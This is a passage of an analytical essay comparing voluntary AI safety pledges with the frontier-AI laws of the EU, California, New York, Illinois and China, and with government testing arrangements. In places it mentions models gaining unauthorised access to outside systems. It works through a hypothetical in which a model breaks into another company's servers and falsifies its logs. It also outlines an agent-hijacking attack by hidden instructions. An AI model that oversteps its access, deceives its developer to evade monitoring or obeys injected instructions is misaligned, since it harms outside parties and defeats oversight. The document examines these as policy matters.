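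The code covers mostly the same topics as the White House commitments: testing, security, public reporting, sharing information about incidents, and marking AI-generated content. Under the code, organisations should also not develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values. This provision comes closer to addressing the danger of lasting tyranny than anything in the White House text, but the code has no test for when a system undermines those values. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" without setting a threshold for capability or computing power, and organisations are expected to act in proportion to the risk.

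The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, added a reporting scheme in February 2025. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on topics including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The shared format makes companies easier to compare. But companies write the answers themselves, so readers can more easily learn that a company has no policy on some danger than that it ignores the policy it has.

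### The Seoul promise to stop

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. Britain and South Korea announced them at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

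The signatories reaffirmed practices that closely match the eight White House promises and added a new obligation. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the company must do:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
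- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and give examples;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme neither develop nor deploy the model;
- assign people and resources to this work;
- publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play, if any.

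The fourth item is the strictest promise in any of these documents, but it depends heavily on the company's own judgement. The company chooses the threshold, with input from its government "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has reached it and whether safeguards have brought the risk back down. The text requires the company to define thresholds so that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. Anyone can check whether a framework exists and whether its thresholds are clear. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because the best evidence would be a cancelled model that outsiders may never have heard of. If a company never cancels a model, outsiders cannot tell whether every model was safe enough or the company judged its own results generously.

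The scope is again relative, since the commitments apply to general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is wider than the July 2023 one because it includes systems that match the best models without exceeding them, but a developer slightly behind the leaders could still claim that the commitments don't apply to it.

Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. This clause covers all the detailed commitments, so a company could argue that it also covers the promise to stop. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge never to release a catastrophically harmful AI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack a robust commitment against releasing systems they judge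 highly dangerous. If that is right, the practice of writing frameworks is most of what remains of the Seoul commitments, and little now supports the promise to stop, which is the strongest in the text.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023 and revised in April 2025, ties decisions to capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

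In July 2025, OpenAI applied this threshold to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company tested it on questions about making biological weapons and on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and had specialists probe it. OpenAI found no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but could not rule it out, so it treated the system as High.

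At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before release, along with stronger security. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its conversations automatically and prepared to ban users who sought help with weapons. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. In this case OpenAI released the product. For the higher "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before its release.

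The example shows a strength of such frameworks. OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to a worrying result, and it treated a doubtful result as a bad one. But the company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and made the final decision, with billions of dollars at stake. What counts as "meaningful" help is also a matter of judgement.

The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the clause has the same problem as Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where one team's carelessness gives the other a reason to take fewer precautions.

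### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the same commitments at Seoul as OpenAI and Google, including the promise to stop. Most other Chinese developers made their promises in China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body that works under government guidance. They promised to test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their systems can do.

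These promises resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones, because they describe general good practice but set no thresholds at which a company must stop. The evidence that companies had kept them would also be similar: test reports, security audits and published descriptions of models. China relies less on these commitments than the United States does on voluntary promises, because Chinese developers must also satisfy regulators before offering many services to the public. However, a foreign government learns little from a promise made to a domestic industry body unless it can see the results.

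### The White House Accord of 2026

The most recent American promise is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or Alex Karp of Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all joined the 2023 commitments.

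The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
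2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer improves on the 2023 promises because it covers training, and so includes unreleased models. It also contains the Accord's most testable promise, since a single unintended break-in would show that a company had failed to keep it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

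The other layers are easier to satisfy. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company planned to check one conversation in a thousand for signs of weapons work and did so, its controls would pass, even if they missed nearly all of that work. An auditor would need a common standard to show that the safeguards were good enough. The Accord doesn't contain one and leaves the matter to the signatories' regular meetings.

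The accord also omits much of what earlier promises included. The companies did not promise to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government. They set no capability thresholds and did not promise to stop. The September text contains no deadlines or penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". It is also unclear which companies the accord covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that the text addresses companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and that far more companies deploy such models than the six that signed.

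The White House announced the deadlines later, on 3 December, when officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls into effect. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

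These dates make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to the Accord. By early 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak team, a deferential auditor and low standards. The reported milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

### The promises compared

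| Commitment | Precision | Models covered | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Low: specific topics, few measurable duties | New models above the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Public reports on major releases; no monitoring body |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Low: broad actions in proportion to risk | "Most advanced" systems, with no figure | Published answers to an OECD questionnaire, from 2025 |
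| Seoul, 2024 | Medium: thresholds required, but each company sets its own | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Published frameworks; further details to governments "as appropriate" |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Low: general good practice | The signatories' AI models and services | Mainly the companies' own disclosure |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Medium on who must check, low on the standard to apply | Frontier models in training and in use, undefined | External auditor and board committee; no duty to publish |

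Between 2023 and 2026, developers' promises shifted from public reporting towards checks inside the company. An auditor with access to unreleased models can find problems that no published report would mention. But if the Accord's private audits replaced the public frameworks required at Seoul, outsiders would know that checks took place but not what they were for.

### Why not simply pass a law?

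Governments can obtain voluntary promises quickly. The White House said the 2023 commitments took effect immediately, while a statute may take years to pass and be out of date by then. Voluntary promises can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. In May 2024, Zhipu, Mistral and OpenAI agreed to the same text, which no legislature could have imposed on all three.

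Voluntary commitments are also flexible, which helps because nobody yet knows which safety measures work best. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and design their measures for purposes other than minimising legal risk. If a law had fixed one test for biological danger in 2023, developers might still be running it long after models had become too capable for it to be useful.

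Supporters also see promises as a trial before legislation. The 2023 White House text called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, predicted that the commitments made there would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but insisted that regulation must accompany them. The Accord also leaves room for legislation, and Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of its principles.

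The trial may not lead to a law, however. A company that has signed a promise can argue that legislation is unnecessary, and a government that opposes regulation has an easy reason to agree. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Companies may also decline to sign, or carry out only the parts that suit them. Even willing companies may struggle to carry out a measure that requires others in the supply chain to change, because a voluntary promise is less likely than a law to persuade those others.

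Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, and that it fit the companies that sign it. A promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models. They also suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did for each commitment, including which actions it would not have taken otherwise. The Accord's signatories could do this without new legislation.

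Better wording would help least with the promises that are most expensive to keep. A bounty scheme or a published test report costs a large developer little and may attract customers who want reliable products. Withholding a finished model could lose a developer much of its market. Its rivals know this, so they have little reason to believe a promise to withhold a model or to slow down in response, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. The case for a law is strongest for such promises, because a legal duty to hold back would also apply to rivals in the same country.

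## What must AI developers disclose by law?

The laws passed so far mostly require AI developers to document how they handle the most serious risks, publish part of that documentation, and report incidents to an authority. They rarely require a developer to withhold a model. The European Union and California already enforce such laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. China has a filing system with a somewhat different purpose.

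### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act and the three state laws identify the most dangerous models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while the states set the threshold at 10^26. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about three days and the states' threshold in about 29.

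Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. It requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The European Commission has more discretion, because it can designate a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or reach justify it.

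The states also apply a size test, placing most of the duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. In California, a young company with one very large model and little revenue would have to publish a short report and notify the state of incidents, but would not need a safety framework. The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large developers, so the state could not use it to fine the young company, even for hiding an incident.

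### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the model against theft, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Little of this becomes public, because providers must publish a summary of their training data but give the technical documentation to the AI Office when it asks.

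Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a process for deciding. A signatory writes a framework and must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets acceptable risk levels in advance, estimates the model's risk, and proceeds only if it judges that risk acceptable. The signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed or no qualified evaluator can be found. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and publishes summaries of the framework and report only where they help to assess or reduce the risks.

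Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 gives no Californian official comparable powers. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

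### California

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

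This definition covers mass-casualty misuse and loss of control fairly well, but covers the other worst-case outcomes poorly. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess how its model might help a president entrench himself by legal means. It also excludes harm to AI systems themselves. And because the harm must come from one incident, a thousand deaths that a model contributed to in separate cases would not count.

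A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, its capability thresholds and safeguards, how it secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played.

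Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The White House commitments of 2023 did not cover this.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules cover blog posts and testimony as well as the required documents. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

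Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

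The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, give the person reporting monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the risk team has to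 rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider group that includes contractors and former staff.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law closely follows California's, requiring identical frameworks and transparency reports and using the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as a marked departure from California's approach. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The final text dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according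 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois went further by requiring annual audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a redacted version of the report, send copies to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and keep the full version until five years after the model is no longer in use, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The law also sets standards for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest.

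The audit is the Illinois law's real advance on California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also presents the whistleblower rules as an advance, but the features it lists, an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, are already in SB 53, as is access to a state hotline.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
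|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10^26; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California |
| Public | Training-data summary; under the Code, summaries of frameworks and reports where useful | Framework; a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus redacted audit reports |
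| Authority only | Full frameworks and model reports (Code); technical documents on request | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; risk summaries | Incident reports; risk summaries |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
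| Whistleblowers | EU directive | Staff who manage serious risks | Nothing in the act | Anonymous channel; state hotline |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

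An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Two other California bills of 2025 dealt with who should check AI developers' work. As introduced, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The two bills complement each other, because the legal defence is justified only if certification is rigorous, and developers that choose and pay their certifiers have an incentive to pick lenient ones.

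### What China requires developers to file

Chinese law regulates services to the public more than models themselves. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies must do this before launching most public chatbots.

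The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power to discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must examine its training data and test the model on banks of questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have filed, but not the assessments.

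Chinese officials therefore learn a good deal about what a chatbot will say before its public release, earlier than California officials hear anything about most models. This filing reveals less about whether a model could help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. The Measures do not cover models that a company never offers to the public. They refer to other laws for fines and let officials suspend a service.

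### When a model breaks into another company's systems

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a practice network, and a set-up mistake leaves a route to the internet open. The model uses it to enter another company's servers, reads some files and stops. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Several developers have disclosed incidents roughly like this.

In California, two of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't apply here because they require death or injury. Another kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangerous acts, but the risk must be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and looking at some files falls far short of that. A developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report the incident.

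The remaining ground for a report is deception. Simply using an open route deceives no one, but the case for a report is much stronger if the model also falsified its logs to keep the developer from noticing. The exemption for tests probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer, and a hacking exercise is not designed for that. It would still be uncertain whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not define. If it did, the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery.

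IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York uses the same test for deception, so the same doubts arise there. The developer would have to report to the new office within 72 hours. In Illinois, whose legislators modeled their law on California's, the developer would have to report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Neither duty takes effect before January 2027. The 24-hour rule would apply in all three states if the model had, for example, entered a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger.

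A report to the EU's AI Office is more likely to be required, but this is also uncertain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires grave harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Reading a company's files may meet the last condition if the files contain personal data. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and mentions cyberattacks as an example, though this arguably means attacks on the developer's own systems. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market unless the test takes place in real-world conditions, which this one did only by accident. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the duties for the riskiest models apply throughout their life, starting with training. A cautious signatory would report within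 five days.

China's Measures would require nothing, because the developer had not offered the model to the public. Under separate rules, companies that run networks must report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a break-in that did no damage would probably fall below the threshold.

American authorities might therefore not learn that a model had acted beyond anyone's intentions unless the developer volunteered the information. That is a weakness in laws meant to give early warning, since officials could learn from a harmless break-in before a harmful one occurs. Legislators could add near misses to the definition. A threshold such as unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would exclude most trivial reports, addressing the likely objection that agencies would receive too many.

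### Could federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state rules on frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the president cannot repeal a state law by order.

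The White House has had more success opposing state bills before they pass. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. In February 2026 the administration told a Utah senator that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside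 audits and incident reporting. These three areas make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different rule, "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. It would be harder to decide whether a state law with faster reports but no audits protects people more than the federal act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

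The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump can veto the bills they pass. California's legislators prepared for a federal system by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

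### A plan of one's own or a list of safeguards

The American laws make developers follow plans they wrote themselves. California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to test it extensively before and after release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 replaced those requirements with published frameworks, an approach that Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls "transparency-first".

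The case for self-written plans is that developers know their own systems better than legislators do, and a single list of safeguards might not suit every developer. A shutdown requirement makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the weights are public, stricter testing before release makes sense instead. Published plans also let officials and researchers compare approaches and learn what works, which they would need to know before writing a good list.

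The law sets the topics a framework must cover but not how strict its commitments must be, so the penalties for breaking a framework give developers a reason to keep theirs vague. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model that raises a novice's success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points, while another promises to "weigh the evidence carefully". If both release a model that raises it by 12 points, only the first has broken its framework and faces a fine.

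The first developer can also loosen its threshold, release the model, and publish the change with a justification within 30 days of making it. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner. But SB 53 provides no period for objections before the looser threshold takes effect.

Audits on the Illinois model partly address this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a step from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. But like the audits under the White House Accord, they measure a developer against its own plan and need not assess whether that plan is good.

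Fixed safeguards do not reward vagueness, and they bind careless developers as well as careful ones. But they become outdated, and a company can pass a required test while ignoring a danger the test does not measure. The EU's Code falls between the two systems. It names the dangers every signatory must assess and the steps it must take, but lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The AI Office receives the developer's full reasoning and can challenge it. For the few dangers that could kill vast numbers of people, this seems better than a plan with no minimum content, provided the AI Office has enough staff who can tell a sound risk assessment from a weak one.

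### Cost, trade secrets and dangerous details

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, produced the industry's best-known estimate of the burden of state AI laws. It estimated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just the few that deal with catastrophic risk, so it is of little use for judging the cost of SB 53.

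At a debate on 1 December, the group's head, Matt Schruers, argued more specifically that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses. He wanted one consistent standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is persuasive for rules on chatbots or age checks, but less so for the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A yearly audit that cost $5 million would take at most 1% of such a company's revenue. The three frontier laws are also so alike that DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard in them. A developer could meet all three incident deadlines by always meeting the shortest one.

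Full disclosure could give away trade secrets or help attackers, so SB 53 limits what becomes public. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read the internal-use reports. From 2027, the public will get an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

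These rules protect the most hazardous details but require considerable trust in developers. The developer initially decides what to redact, and SB 53 provides for no routine check of whether the redactions were necessary. Readers may not be able to tell whether a redacted test result was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Confidential reports to officials solve this problem only if those officials have the expertise to understand them.

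## What do governments, outside testers and rival developers learn in confidence?

AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, employ the officials best able to understand a developer's confidential test results. Neither the American nor the British institute can demand a model or keep one off the market, so both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Developers also pass warnings to one another through an industry body. Since October 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

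### What government testers see

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

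Developers frequently give versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A tester whose requests are all refused cannot tell what the model would do for a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

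By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST announced the total but did not name the models or give the results. It set out no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release, and it described the changes that follow from testing as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

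The UK's AI Security Institute gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them, but keeps details of its methods secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass its tests. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

In a case from July 2025, a confidential finding led to a repair. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent, which it had treated as a "High" biological risk, so that officials could learn how the system worked. CAISI attacked the product after its release and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the system's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate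 the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British institute spent the same summer attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let it see unreleased designs for those safeguards, switch some of them off and read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters in response.

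OpenAI published this account itself. The flaws took little work to repair and were embarrassing enough that any company would have wanted to fix them. A harder test would be a finding that required months of retraining while a rival was about to release its own model. Nothing in the agreements would then stop the developer from releasing on schedule, and the public might never learn that the testers had objected.

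### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on government access to new models. It lets developers give officials access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) links the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale.

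The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, consults others and decides which models the government may include. President Trump's executive order contains no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the benchmarking is classified, so outsiders may be unable to tell why officials included one model and left out another.

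Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concerns about American competitiveness. The earlier version would have had companies share models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), which cites The New York Times. If that is right, the final order shortened the maximum period and dropped the minimum. A developer that hands over its model two days before release is still within the final order's "up to 30 days", but two days is far too short to test seriously whether the model can help attack a power grid.

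OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the obvious participants, because all five already had agreements with CAISI when Trump signed the order, but those agreements don't automatically enrol them in the new scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which also cover biological and chemical weapons. Companies that take part could get some confidentiality protection for what they share, and Taft thinks participation may become an industry norm. But like the red-teaming promise of 2023, the order does not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

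### What rivals tell one another

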